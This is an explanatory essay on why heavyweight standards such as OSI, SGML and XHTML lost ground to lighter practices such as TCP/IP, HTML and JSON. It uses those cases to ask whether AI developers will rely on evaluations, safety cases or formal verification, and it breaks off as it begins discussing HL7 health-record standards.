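# Why heavyweight formal standards lose to lightweight practice, and what that predicts for AI safety methods

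## What are heavyweight and lightweight methods, and what does losing mean?

Engineers can use heavyweight or lightweight methods to decide how a computer system should work and whether it works well enough. A heavyweight method is a standard or procedure that requires a lot of specification, documentation or proof before it gives any benefit. Engineers write out the rules, the design or the proof in full and then build to it. A lightweight practice is a way of working that people can adopt in small pieces, that gives some benefit at once and that they correct as they use it. Engineers start with something small that runs and fix its faults as they find them.

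In several well-known cases, heavyweight methods were backed by governments, standards bodies or eminent computer scientists but still ended up with few users. The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) network standards gave way to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet now runs on. SGML, an elaborate international standard for marking up documents, gave way on the web to the much simpler HTML. Mathematical specification of programs never became as common as testing, and project methods that required extensive planning and documentation lost ground to "agile" ones.

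AI safety now involves a similar choice. Before each release, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) has to decide whether the model is safe enough and what to show outsiders. It can run tests and write up the results. It can go further and write a safety case, a full argument that the risk is acceptable. In principle, it could also prove mathematically that the system will never do certain things.

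Developers ordinarily test a model and write up the results. Anthropic announced its latest release on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the matching system card, a long document of test results, has chapters on biological threats, cyberattack and the model's behaviour as an agent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines two of the routes, testing and safety cases. Google first tests how close a model has come to a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. If the model has reached none of Google's thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable on that ground alone. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case.

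The history of computing might help predict which of these methods developers will rely on as models grow more capable. But "heavyweight" and "lost" are loose words, and the old contests resemble the new one only in some respects.

### Tests, arguments and proofs

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, which the developer uses as evidence about risk. Similarly, a driving examiner watches a candidate for half an hour and infers how they will drive for years. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September predecessors of the current models, Anthropic judged from its tests that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

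A safety case is an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, together with the evidence for it. Suppose two parents are deciding whether their eight-year-old may walk to school alone. Their objective is a walk no riskier than they are willing to accept. Their argument is that the route has one dangerous road and that the child can cross it safely. Their evidence is that they have watched the child cross it ten times and that a crossing guard is on duty. The scope is weekday mornings while the guard is there. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names the same four components. In its sketch for an AI model, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the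 argument is convincing. Evaluations can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the case must also explain why their results are enough.

The risk report falls somewhere between the two. A developer periodically publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models, but does not have to prove that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic introduced its version in February 2026.

A formal specification is a statement in mathematical language of what a system must do. For example, a web shop might need to list whole-number prices from low to high. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives this specification for a sorted list *l*: for any two positions *i* and *j*, if *i* < *j* then *l*[*i*] ≤ *l*[*j*]. Any particular list unambiguously meets or fails it. But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, so the shop also needs a clause requiring the output to contain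 exactly the items in the input.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its formal specification. A proof about the shop's sorting routine covers every possible list, whereas a tester tries a few hundred. People often write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that checks each step. The proof is only as good as the specification, and most requirements are not initially stated in mathematical terms. Wayne's example is a program that should tell parks from birds. "Must not help anyone build a weapon" seems at least as hard to specify mathematically.

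### What makes a method heavy

Software developers were arguing about the weight of their methods by 2000. Fowler (2000), in *The New Methodology (Original)*, traced the word "heavy" to the complaint that following the method slowed the whole project down. ADTmag's *Lightweight Methodologies Guru Holds Forth at SD West Conference* (2001) reported that most developers still used heavy methods. Cockburn (2000), in *Selecting a Project's Methodology*, defined weight as size times density, where size is the number of elements in a method (deliverables, milestones, quality measures and so on) and density is the detail and consistency that each demands. He attached no numbers to either. His definition also describes the method on paper, but adoption depends on what the method is like to take up. Four features describe that more closely, and an observer can measure each of them at least roughly.

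The most important difference between heavyweight and lightweight methods is probably how many hours of work they require before the first benefit. Jackson and Wing, in *Lightweight formal methods*, estimated that proof usually costs ten times as much as specification, and that specification alone often exceeds a project's budget. They concluded that industry would have no reason to adopt formal methods until the benefits came immediately. Easterbrook (2003), in *How much formality*, presented the same complaint to students at Toronto, that formal methods take more effort and their benefits come later.

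Methods also differ in whether people can adopt them in part, which can be measured by the smallest piece that is useful by itself. A team can add one test and learn something from it the same day. Half a safety case is much less useful, because a gap in the argument leaves the conclusion unsupported.

Methods also differ in how they treat errors and deviations. In the heavy approach Fowler described, developers get a full picture of the customer's requirements before building, have the customer sign it off, then set up procedures to limit later changes. Light methods assume that the requirements will change and plan in detail only a few weeks ahead. Formal proof is stricter than either. Wayne shows that a proof about a C++ program can be wrong if it assumes something as basic as *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*, because C++ does not define what happens when a sum exceeds the largest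 integer the machine can hold.

Finally, methods differ in who may change them and how fast. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards through a seven-stage process that can take 10 to 12 years, according to speakers cited in *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023). Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whenever it chooses. It replaced the whole text in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

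The three ways of justifying a release come out differently on these features:

| Feature | Evaluations with a write-up | Safety case | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the first benefit | One test | Most of the argument, plus a review | A specification, then a proof that costs far more |
| Adoption in part | Easy, test by test | Hard, though the scope can be narrow | Possible for chosen properties, if the programming language allows it |
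| Errors and deviations | Rerun the test or add another | The system counts as unsafe until someone closes the gap | The checker rejects a faulty step; a false assumption can void the result |
| Who may change it | The developer | The developer, but a reviewer and a decision-maker have to accept the result | Whoever controls the specification, often at the price of new proof work |

Formality is different from weight and is not one of the four features. The price-list specification above is entirely formal and takes a minute to write. Jackson and Wing wanted formal methods to be light in this way. They advised engineers to model only the parts of a system whose risks justify the effort, in a language simple enough for a computer to analyse. They also advised them to settle for a tool that finds errors reliably instead of seeking complete proof. Cockburn called Extreme Programming, an early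 agile method that relies on conversation, index cards and constant testing, "extremely light and rigorous".

An informal process can be very heavy. Wayne describes Cleanroom, a way of developing software that uses comprehensive documentation, careful analysis of how a program runs and extensive code review, but no proofs. System cards are also informal, and they have become very long. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, and an earlier one reached 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Producing them takes a lot of labour, but the practice is still light on most of the features in the table, since a developer can add or drop a test without disturbing the others. A large process is much easier to adopt when each part is useful as it is added than when the whole must be complete before it is worth anything.

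Cockburn thought heavier, more laborious methods were justified when an undetected fault could do more harm. He sorted systems by whether such a fault could lead to a loss of comfort, of money the owner can spare, of money the owner cannot replace, or of life. A bowling league can jot down on a scrap of paper how people will use its match-tracking software. For a nuclear power plant, he expected the same kind of description to follow a fixed template and go through version control, reviews and sign-offs.

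### Four things that "losing" can mean

People who say that a heavyweight method lost may have any of four outcomes in mind.

- Displacement: most users who could have taken the heavyweight method use a simpler rival instead. This happened to OSI networking.
- Survival in a niche: a small group for whom the method pays goes on using it. Fowler's example is the group behind NASA's space shuttle software, which had a large team, plenty of time and stable requirements.
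- Absorption: the winner takes over parts of the loser. The compiler for the programming language Rust proves that ordinary code is free of certain memory errors, and the programmer never has to write a proof.
- Survival by mandate: a government or large buyer requires the method, so people use it whether or not they would have chosen it. The maker of a high-risk medical device assembles evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration because it cannot lawfully sell the device without approval.

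A method can have several of these outcomes at once, so whether it lost depends on which users one counts. Most software projects don't use formal verification. It has a niche in products such as CompCert, a C compiler proved to translate programs correctly, and programmers use a weaker form of it every day in type systems.

Forecasts about AI require the same care. Developers might stop writing documents called safety cases but move the best of the reasoning into their risk reports, which would be absorption. Google reserves safety cases for models above a threshold, so they could become a niche practice if few models cross it, or a general one if nearly all do. If a law required safety cases, their use would be weak evidence that developers found them worthwhile.

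### Working together and being safe

The old contests also involved two kinds of standard. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* separates compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together, from quality standards, which set a level of performance or safety that a product has to reach. (It has a third class for measurement.) Railway gauge is a compatibility standard, while a rule for how long a wall must resist fire is a quality standard. The builder needs some way to show that the wall meets that rule. Assurance methods supply such grounds for confidence in a particular product, and they include safety cases, evaluations and formal verification.

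Compatibility standards have a strong network effect, meaning that each user gets more value from the standard as more people use it. A railway with its own gauge cannot run its trains on anyone else's track, however good the gauge. An early lead in users can therefore decide which standard wins, and a technically better one that arrives late may never catch up. Assurance methods have a much weaker network effect. The owner of a building can learn about it from a fire test even if no other builder in the country uses the same test. Wider use still helps somewhat, because reviewers and regulators get faster at reading a kind of document they see often.

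Protocols and assurance methods also fail differently. When two computers do not share a protocol, no message gets through and both owners know within seconds, but a poor assurance method can go unnoticed for years, until something like a fire exposes it. The person who pays for assurance is often not the one who gains, since much of the benefit goes to neighbours, passengers or the public. The World Bank finds that standards to limit harm to others are mostly mandatory, whereas those that solve coordination problems can be voluntary or mandatory.

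OSI and SGML were interoperability standards, meant to let different systems work together. Formal specification is an assurance tool, and the document-heavy project methods are closer to it than to networking standards, because a team gets the benefit and does the extra work on its own project whatever other firms do. OSI's defeat is the most famous of the four cases, but it is weak evidence about safety cases to the extent that network effects caused it. A rival's head start is less of a threat to an assurance method. But a developer also gains little from other developers using safety cases, so a safety case has to be worth the effort to each developer separately unless someone else requires it.

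## Why did TCP/IP displace OSI?

In the mid-1980s most people with authority over computer networks expected OSI to link the world's machines. Computer makers, telephone companies, European governments and the US Defense Department all backed it. The network that ran on TCP/IP had only about 2,000 machines in 1986, most of them in the United States, according to Jakobs's *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* Ten years later TCP/IP was the standard almost everywhere, and work on OSI had nearly stopped.

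### From a rejected proposal to a revolt

Both sets of standards grew out of packet switching, in which the sending computer breaks a message into small blocks, the network carries them separately, and the receiving computer reassembles them. The historian Andrew Russell recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013) that engineers disagreed about how the network should carry the blocks. Some wanted datagrams, which travel independently, with no connection set up beforehand. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which suited their existing businesses. With a virtual circuit, the network sets up a connection first, as it does for a phone call.

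In 1975 an international group of researchers under Vint Cerf agreed on a datagram protocol and submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. The telecom engineers who dominated the committee rejected the protocol as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned from the research group and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where they developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to OSI.

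The OSI committee began in 1977, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) accepted a British proposal for standards that would let computers from different makers work together. Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chaired the committee, and dozens of delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in 1978. That year Bachman asked a conference audience whether they could imagine ten rival computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing on anything in the foreseeable future.

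Bachman started with a reference model that divided communication into seven layers. Cables belong to layer 1, for example, the transport of data to layer 4, and email to layer 7. Separate committees could then write protocols for each layer. Every proposal had to pass through four stages: working draft, draft proposed international standard, draft international standard and international standard. Russell's main text and Jakobs both date the finished model to 1984, which fits its formal designation, ISO 7498:1984. (The timeline beside Russell's article gives May 1983.)

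Governments committed to OSI before there were many OSI products to buy. The National Research Council (1985) expected OSI transport software to be on sale soon and advised the Defense Department to switch to it from TCP/IP. In 1988 the US Commerce Department announced that federal agencies would have to buy OSI products starting in August 1990.

By 1989 even OSI's supporters were losing patience. Brian Carpenter, one of its advocates, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" In *Why did TCP win?*, a discussion on the internet-history mailing list, Carpenter (2025) recalled writing the accompanying paper about 30 metres from the office where Tim Berners-Lee was proposing the Web. Berners-Lee designed the Web for TCP/IP because his colleagues had already concluded it was the future.

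The last open fight came in July 1992. TCP/IP's designers had not foreseen how much the internet's addressing and routing would have to grow, and several leaders of its standards bodies recommended considering OSI protocols as a remedy. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then ousted those leaders. David Clark, an internet engineer, coined the phrase "rough consensus and running code" that year. Russell's earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats the phrase as a statement of the engineers' political and technical values.

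### How one compromise multiplied the work

Within OSI, computer engineers continued to argue for connectionless protocols (datagrams) and telecom engineers for connection-oriented ones (virtual circuits). Neither side gave way, so they put both into the standard as options.

Jakobs notes that the OSI standards used options throughout, and that products that fully complied with them often could not work together. Ten independent yes-or-no options would allow 1,024 different products that all conform. If one company builds only the connectionless network service and another builds only the connection-oriented one, both products conform to OSI but cannot exchange packets. A company that wants to sell to everyone has to build both and test each with the layers above and below, which is expensive.

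TCP/IP's designers had settled on a network that carries only datagrams, using IP. If a program needs a reliable, ordered stream of data, the computers at the two ends create one with TCP. In a message quoted in *Why did TCP win?* (Purvy, 2025), Dave Crocker, another internet veteran, stressed that TCP/IP ran the same way over every kind of network and OSI did not.

Buyers of OSI therefore needed yet another document, a "profile", to say which options to use. The US government's was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, wrote that agencies needed it because some of OSI's options were incompatible. Companies and prospective users had been meeting four times a year since 1983 to agree on the details. Yet the second version, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), added a connection-oriented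 network service and a connectionless transport protocol as optional purchases. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

Some delegates also had reasons to go slowly. ISO's rules let any interested party take part, including IBM, which had a large proprietary networking business to protect. John Day, a US delegate, remembered IBM's representatives stepping into other delegates' disputes so skilfully that they "played them like a violin". Even the choice between "will comply" and "should comply" drew complaints.

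### Two ways to send a message

Email shows what this meant for a programmer. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) described the internet's method, SMTP, in 68 pages. In one example, Smith, on a machine named Alpha, writes to Jones, Green and Brown on a machine named Beta. Alpha first sends the command MAIL with Smith's address, and Beta accepts. Alpha then sends RCPT once for each recipient. Beta accepts Jones and Brown but returns an error for Green, who has no mailbox there. Finally, Alpha sends DATA and the text, ending with a line that contains only a full stop, and Jones and Brown get the message. Besides these three commands, Postel required a receiving machine to support only a greeting, a reset and a few other basics.

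OSI's email standard was X.400, which the CCITT published in 1984. It was much more ambitious. Guay (2026), in *Email could have been X.400 times better*, lists features that included recalling a message, scheduling its delivery and finding out when someone had read it. X.400 also provided for attachments and non-English letters eight years before internet email had them. The two standards compare as follows:

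| | SMTP, 1982 | X.400, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 68 pages | 327 pages by Jakobs's count, 266 by Guay's |
| What it runs on | Any reliable channel that keeps data in order | A complete set of OSI protocols, some of them unfinished |
| How it describes sending | Exact commands in a fixed order | Mostly the result that the software must achieve |
| Example of an address | Harald.Alvestrand@uninett.no | C=no; ADMD=; PRMD=uninett; O=uninett; S=alvestrand; G=harald |
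| Form of the data | Text | Binary |

An engineer could diagnose a faulty SMTP server by connecting to it and typing commands by hand. *X.400 is a binary format, Internet Mail looks like text* (1995) reports that this was impossible with X.400, and that SMTP's openness also made it easier to fake mail.

Most of X.400's early trouble came from depending on other unfinished work. A company that wanted only email also had to install the OSI layers underneath it. The presentation layer was not ready in 1984, so X.400's designers bypassed it and had to rework the design in 1988. The directory for looking up people's addresses also did not appear until 1988. The CCITT published standards only once every four years, so the designers had to issue an immature version in 1984 or wait until 1988. Jakobs describes X.400's security provisions as extremely sketchy, though Guay counts built-in encryption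 among its advantages.

The 1984 version of X.400, OSI's mail standard, was also designed for an outdated setup, in which people read mail on terminals attached to a large machine that ran day and night. Office workers were moving to personal computers, which they switched off in the evening, and the standard included no message store to hold their mail while the computers were off.

Early X.400 products from different companies could rarely exchange messages, although the standard was created to make that possible. Day (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, agreed with a complaint that X.400's designers had tried to fix everything at once, and added that they had ignored pleas to make it modular so that not everyone would have to build all of it. SMTP users later got attachments through MIME, an extension whose designers looked for the smallest set of changes to existing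 mail systems.

### Did informality win?

The usual explanation is that quick, informal engineering beat slow committees. Landweber (2015), a participant, writes in *Untold Internet* that OSI collapsed under its cumbersome procedures while internet engineers kept testing prototype code. But he also notes that two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, supported the internet steadily throughout the 1980s.

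The Defense Department paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and companies could use the protocols for free. Makers of OSI equipment had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Participants disagree about how much the Unix code mattered. Carpenter puts it among the main reasons for TCP/IP's success, whereas Crocker thinks Unix's market share was too small to affect the outcome.

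TCP/IP also had a mandate of its own. On 1 January 1983 DARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on the ARPANET, the research network it funded. Its contractors, who included the leading US computer science departments, had to convert or lose their connection. Noel Chiappa, an early internet engineer, argues in *OSI stack* that this created the community of users that eventually drove out every rival. DARPA also paid for many of the implementations these users needed. Chiappa thinks TCP/IP succeeded mainly because it acquired users first, and the network effect then widened its lead.

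Government money alone doesn't explain the outcome, because OSI had plenty of it too. Landweber says most governments outside the United States actively opposed the internet, and he puts the money wasted in the billions. OSI also had years with little competition for business customers. The managers of the internet's government-subsidised backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992, so a company that wanted to connect different makers' computers had good reason to wait for OSI. Usable OSI products still didn't arrive. In the same discussion, Crocker (2025) remembered a conference speaker in about 1990 who admitted that OSI had always been two years from practical use. The speaker insisted that things had changed, but advised the audience to plan for 1992, which was again about two years away.

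Russell blames OSI's openness. Everyone with an interest could take part, and the committees could not reconcile the participants' demands. Bob Purvy, who worked on internet standards, similarly argues that nobody in OSI could enforce a rejection, so bad ideas were included along with good ones.

Jakobs doubts explanations that credit the internet's way of making standards. The internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also let anyone speak and had no good way to handle people who obstructed its work. The IETF was founded only in 1986, two years after the first X.400 standard came out. In his view, X.400 failed because of its own flaws before SMTP became a serious rival.

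Openness probably hurt OSI mainly while its basic design was still unsettled. Cerf and Kahn worked out TCP/IP's foundations with one funder and a small group of contractors, and outsiders joined once the system was running. The internet's later history also suggests that an informal process is not enough to easily displace a protocol that everyone already uses. The engineers who rejected OSI's protocols in 1992 defined their own replacement for IP, IPv6, in 1996, but by 2013 it carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic.

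The participants in the 2025 discussion were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. Most had been on the TCP/IP side, and Crocker had been selling TCP/IP products. Carpenter's account is more credible because he had supported OSI. Russell also changed his view. After Day, who had worked on both systems, told him that his 2006 article missed much of the story, Russell interviewed people from the OSI side and went back to the archives.

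This evidence suggests that OSI's heavy design delayed it, and that subsidies and a forced changeover put TCP/IP in place as a working alternative before OSI arrived. Crocker recalled people saying at the time that OSI created the demand and TCP filled it.

### Why the US mandate failed

GOSIP became compulsory for federal purchases on 15 August 1990. A trade guide of the period, *GOSIP*, described the requirement as "forcing TCP/IP into retirement", but it was much weaker than the ARPANET changeover.

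GOSIP, the US government's OSI purchasing standard, covered only new networks and major upgrades, so agencies could leave existing systems alone. An agency's head could waive it if OSI would interfere with the agency's mission or cost too much. Cerf and Mills stressed that agencies could also buy other protocols and use them in the same network. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI software and keep using TCP/IP. An inter-agency group wrote the standard and NIST issued it, but NIST was not responsible for enforcing it.

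Agencies also had too few OSI products to buy. The first version of GOSIP covered only two applications, email and file transfer, and agencies did not have to ask for OSI's remote-login service until October 1992. By June of that year, NIST had issued a bulletin, *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992), advising readers on how to choose a strategy because complete open systems were not yet available. Bradner observed in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that TCP/IP use had continued to grow despite the mandate.

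In 1993 the government appointed a panel to review its policy of requiring OSI. NIST's *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* acknowledged that there were fewer commercial products for OSI than for the internet protocols, and that many agencies had already invested heavily in internet systems. The panel recommended ending the requirement. According to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, which panel member Milo Medin presented in March 1994, American organisations that commented on the draft favoured it by two to one, while comments from abroad were three to one against it.

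The Commerce Department dropped the requirement in May 1995, in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). Agencies could still buy OSI products, but they could also choose other open standards, including the IETF's.

ARPA had been in a far stronger position in 1983. It paid for the network and much of the new software, and it could cut off anyone who did not convert. GOSIP was a purchasing rule for products that were often unavailable, and it left the old networks running.

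### What survived

TCP/IP networks absorbed parts of OSI that are still in everyday use. When a browser checks that a secure website is genuine, it reads an X.509 certificate, a format that began as part of X.500, OSI's directory standard. Many companies keep their staff accounts in directories that programs consult through LDAP, the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol. LDAP's designers simplified the X.500 access protocol and ran it directly over TCP/IP.

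Large network operators still use IS-IS, an OSI protocol for choosing the routes data takes. The designers of OSPF, its main internet counterpart, drew on an early draft of IS-IS. X.400 has a niche in aviation, where airlines and control towers use systems derived from it to exchange flight plans and other operational messages.

Engineers also kept OSI's vocabulary. They still call an application-level firewall a "layer 7" firewall, though TCP/IP doesn't divide neatly into seven layers.

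## Why did HTML spread where SGML did not?

Tim Berners-Lee passed over OSI when he built the Web, but he took the look of HTML from another ISO standard, the Standard Generalized Markup Language (SGML), adopted in 1986 as ISO 8879. Unlike OSI, SGML worked. Sperberg-McQueen (2008), in *Ten years of XML, twenty years of SGML*, called it a niche technology but remarked that none of its users ever went back. Few people outside large organisations ever took it up.

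### What SGML was for

Markup means labels inside a text. An author labels one phrase as a title and another as a warning, and separate programs use the labels to print, search or reuse the text. In *Semantics and the Web*, St. Laurent (2021) traces the idea to the publishing industry of the late 1960s and writes that three IBM employees developed a language from it. According to O'Reilly's *SGML's Legacy*, SGML had some success in the US military and in aerospace, where a technical document could run to tens of thousands of pages.

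SGML has no fixed set of labels. Each organisation defines its own in a document type definition (DTD), which says what a document of a certain kind may contain and in what order. A DTD for repair manuals might include this line:

`<!ELEMENT procedure - - (title, warning*, step+)>`

A procedure then consists of a title, any number of warnings and at least one step, in that order. A validating parser, which checks documents against their DTD, rejects a procedure that has a warning after the last step. Microsoft's *XML and Draconian Error Handling* notes that SGML required every document to have a DTD and obey it. This check is worth having for an aircraft maker with hundreds of technical writers.

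The two hyphens in the example mean that writers must include both the opening and closing tags. If the DTD's designer replaced the second hyphen with the letter O in a similar line for `step`, writers could omit the closing tag. That saves typing but makes the software harder to write. A program that reads `<step>Remove the panel.<step>Unplug the battery.` has to check the DTD to determine that one step cannot contain another, so the first must have ended. Designers could also change the punctuation, so that `{title}` or `.title` meant the same as `<title>`. Sperberg-McQueen adds that the grammar was ambiguous in hundreds of places.

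The SGML specification was more than 150 technical pages long, and O'Reilly reports that almost no software ever implemented all of it. As with OSI's options, programs that supported different subsets were often incompatible. Besides a parser, buyers needed an editor, a way to format the output and somewhere to store the documents, and they often hired consultants to fit these together. St. Laurent recalls that even the commercial products were "generally software projects more than software tools".

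### One forgotten tag

In 1989, at the physics laboratory CERN, Berners-Lee slightly extended a sample set of tags that came with SGML. The result, HTML, looked like SGML, but browsers did not check pages against a DTD. Authors typed a page in any text editor, opened it in a browser and saw the result. Champeon (1999), in *History*, a message to a mailing list for XML developers, wrote that HTML had solved in a few months the display problems that had plagued SGML for ten years. (He also thought HTML was doomed, because it neglected structure.)

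Suppose a clinic's web page contains two short paragraphs, and the author has forgotten to close the bold tag `<b>` in the first:

`<p>Take <b>two tablets daily.</p>`
`<p>Do not drive.</p>`

| Software | What it does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Validating SGML parser with HTML's DTD | Reports an error, because the DTD does not let authors omit the end of `b` | Nothing, if the publisher insists on valid files, until someone fixes the tag |
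| XML parser | Stops at the first `</p>`, because `b` is still open | An error message, at most with the text before the error |
| Present-day browser reading HTML | Ends the paragraph, remembers that bold is still on and reopens it in the next one | Both paragraphs, with everything from "two tablets" onward in bold |

When a browser tolerated a markup error, the reader might see a sentence in bold by accident but could still use the page. Under strict parsing, one mistake by the author could stop an otherwise fine page from displaying. Clean markup mainly helped people other than the author, such as programmers who later wanted to extract data from the page.

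Most authors therefore never bothered to write valid HTML. In January 2008 the browser maker Opera ran 3.5 million pages through the standard validator for its *MAMA* survey, and 4.13 per cent passed. Earlier surveys had found 0.71 per cent of 2.0 million pages valid in December 2001 and 2.58 per cent of 1.0 million in June 2006. According to *MAMA*'s longer write-up, all three drew on DMoz, a web directory, so they are comparable but not random samples of the Web. Popular sites did little better. W3C's *Alexa Global Top 500 against HTML 5 validation* (2008) reports that Brian Wilson tested 487 of the 500 most visited sites and found 32 valid.

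Even people with a stake in the standards broke them. Only about a fifth of the companies that belonged to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the Web's standards, had a valid front page. Fewer than half of the pages that displayed a badge claiming validity were valid. About 82 per cent of pages made with Apple's iWeb, a program that wrote the markup for its users, were valid, compared with 3.4 per cent for the next-best editor. Authors can meet a strict standard with almost no effort when software writes the markup, but most software makers had not tried to make their programs produce valid pages.

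### Should software forgive mistakes?

Browsers followed Jon Postel's robustness principle for internet protocols: be conservative in what you send and "liberal in what you accept". When all the machines on a network do this, the network keeps running despite small faults in each.

Critics objected that tolerating errors in markup leads to more of them. Gregorio (2003), in *Positive Feedback Loops and XML*, described a race to the bottom in which tolerant software lets authors get sloppier, and the next program has to tolerate still more. The developer of XOM, a library for reading XML, refused to accept malformed documents for this reason. *In Praise of Draconian Error Handling, Part 2* adds that each tool corrects errors in its own way, until there might as well be no specification.

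Lenient parsing also creates a security risk. A site that publishes visitors' comments has to remove any program code from them, and its filter has to account for how browsers repair broken markup. If a browser makes a repair that the filter doesn't account for, an attacker can use it to get code past the filter. In 2005 Samy Kamkar released a self-copying script that reached about a million MySpace users. MySpace removed the word "javascript" from profiles, but Kamkar put a line break in the middle of the word, which some browsers still accepted.

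XML was a reduced SGML. Bray (1999), in *History*, recalled inviting an SGML conference in 1996 to throw out 80 per cent of the standard. He then joined the W3C committee that did much of this. Sperberg-McQueen, another member, lists among its aims as few optional features as possible, "ideally zero". Informally, the members wanted at most 20 pages of rules and a parser that a decent programmer could write in a week. XML required authors to close every tag, so a program could read a document without its DTD. The W3C published XML in February 1998.

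The committee disagreed about how software should handle malformed markup. According to W3C's archived wiki page *DraconianErrorHandling*, the "Draconians" wanted software to treat any error as fatal, while the "Tolerants" wanted something closer to what browsers did. The Draconians won by seven votes to four in May 1997. James Clark, the group's technical lead, was on the losing side and said he would go on giving users of his software the choice, even if the standard forbade it.

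Bray (2007), in *XML 2*, defended strictness with the example of a €2,000,000 electronic trade. He argued that if a tag is missing, nobody wants the computer to guess what the message meant. He conceded that nobody should reject a picture of a kitten over a misplaced "&". A reader named Mark replied that Bray had confused error recovery with guessing, since a program can recover without guessing if the standard defines exactly how.

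### XHTML and the return of HTML

The W3C tried to bring XML's strict rules to the Web with XHTML, a version of HTML rewritten to follow them. Sivonen's *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG* distinguishes two things that were called XHTML. If a server labelled a page as XML, the browser stopped at the first error. If it labelled the same page as ordinary HTML, the browser tolerated errors as usual. Authors could therefore write in the new style without being held to XML's strict handling of errors. In Opera's survey, 13.4 per cent of pages that declared an XHTML type were valid, which was better than average but far from what the standard required.

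Real XHTML offered little benefit. Lawson, a web developer, called XML on the Web "all risk and no advantage". Internet Explorer could not read it, and browsers that could did nothing special with it. A single badly formed comment from a visitor could stop the whole page from loading. *Strictness and correctness* (Batchelder, 2007) quotes Jeff Atwood, who thought the 1997 vote had destroyed XHTML's future.

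Browser makers had no reason to enforce strictness either. An entry on Willison's weblog calls strict error handling an unstable equilibrium in game theory, because it lasts only until one browser maker breaks the rule. If one browser shows a broken page and its rival shows an error message, users will switch to the one that shows the page.

In 2007 the W3C set up separate groups for HTML and for XHTML 2, a more ambitious successor. In 2009 it announced in *XHTML 2 Working Group Expected to Stop Work End of 2009* that it would let the XHTML 2 group lapse and put more resources into HTML5.

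HTML5's editor, Ian Hickson, had argued in 2004 that authors would write invalid pages whatever the standard required. If the standard didn't define how to handle those pages, programmers would have to copy the dominant browser, including its accidental behavior. He wanted standards to forbid the errors and also specify exactly how browsers should handle them, as HTML5 does. On the clinic's page, its rules require the browser to reopen the bold tag in the second paragraph, so every browser that follows them shows the same thing. The rules also help a comment filter predict how the browser will read a page, though a filter that simplifies them can still get this wrong.

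HTML5 is a very long and exact specification, but only a handful of browser makers have to implement its error rules. Millions of authors can ignore those rules, whereas everyone who wrote an SGML document had to be precise.

### From XML to JSON

XML did better outside the browser. In the early 2000s programmers used it for many purposes, such as messages between companies and configuration files. They also added namespaces, schemas and web-service standards to it, and the short specification grew into what St. Laurent calls a library.

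Many of these programmers only wanted to send simple data between programs. A patient's record in XML might be `<patient><name>Ann</name><age>41</age></patient>`. The receiving program has to search a document tree and determine whether "41" is a number or text. Douglas Crockford took a simpler notation from the programming language JavaScript and called it JSON. The JSON standard is 16 pages long. The same record in JSON is `{"name": "Ann", "age": 41}`, which a program can turn directly into the kind of object it already works with.

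JSON's advantage over XML was that programmers had less to learn and less code to write. Error tolerance can't explain why it spread, because JSON tolerates errors no better than XML: a standard parser rejects a record with a missing quotation mark. This strictness causes programmers little trouble, since programs write most JSON and rarely omit a quotation mark.

SGML and XML kept the users for whom document structure is worth the effort. Aerospace firms and armed forces maintain the same manuals for decades and benefit from checking them. Publishers use XML formats for books and ebooks, including some, such as DocBook, that began in SGML. Microsoft Office also saves its files as XML, but the program writes the tags and most users never see them.

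### Health records: from HL7 version 3 to FHIR

Hospitals have had a similar contest, in a field where a garbled message can harm a patient. HL7, the main standards body for health data, began work on a more rigorous version 3 of its standard in the mid-1990s, when version 2 was already in wide use. Designers derived all of version 3's messages from one abstract model of health care, the Reference Information Model, by narrowing it step by step for each purpose.

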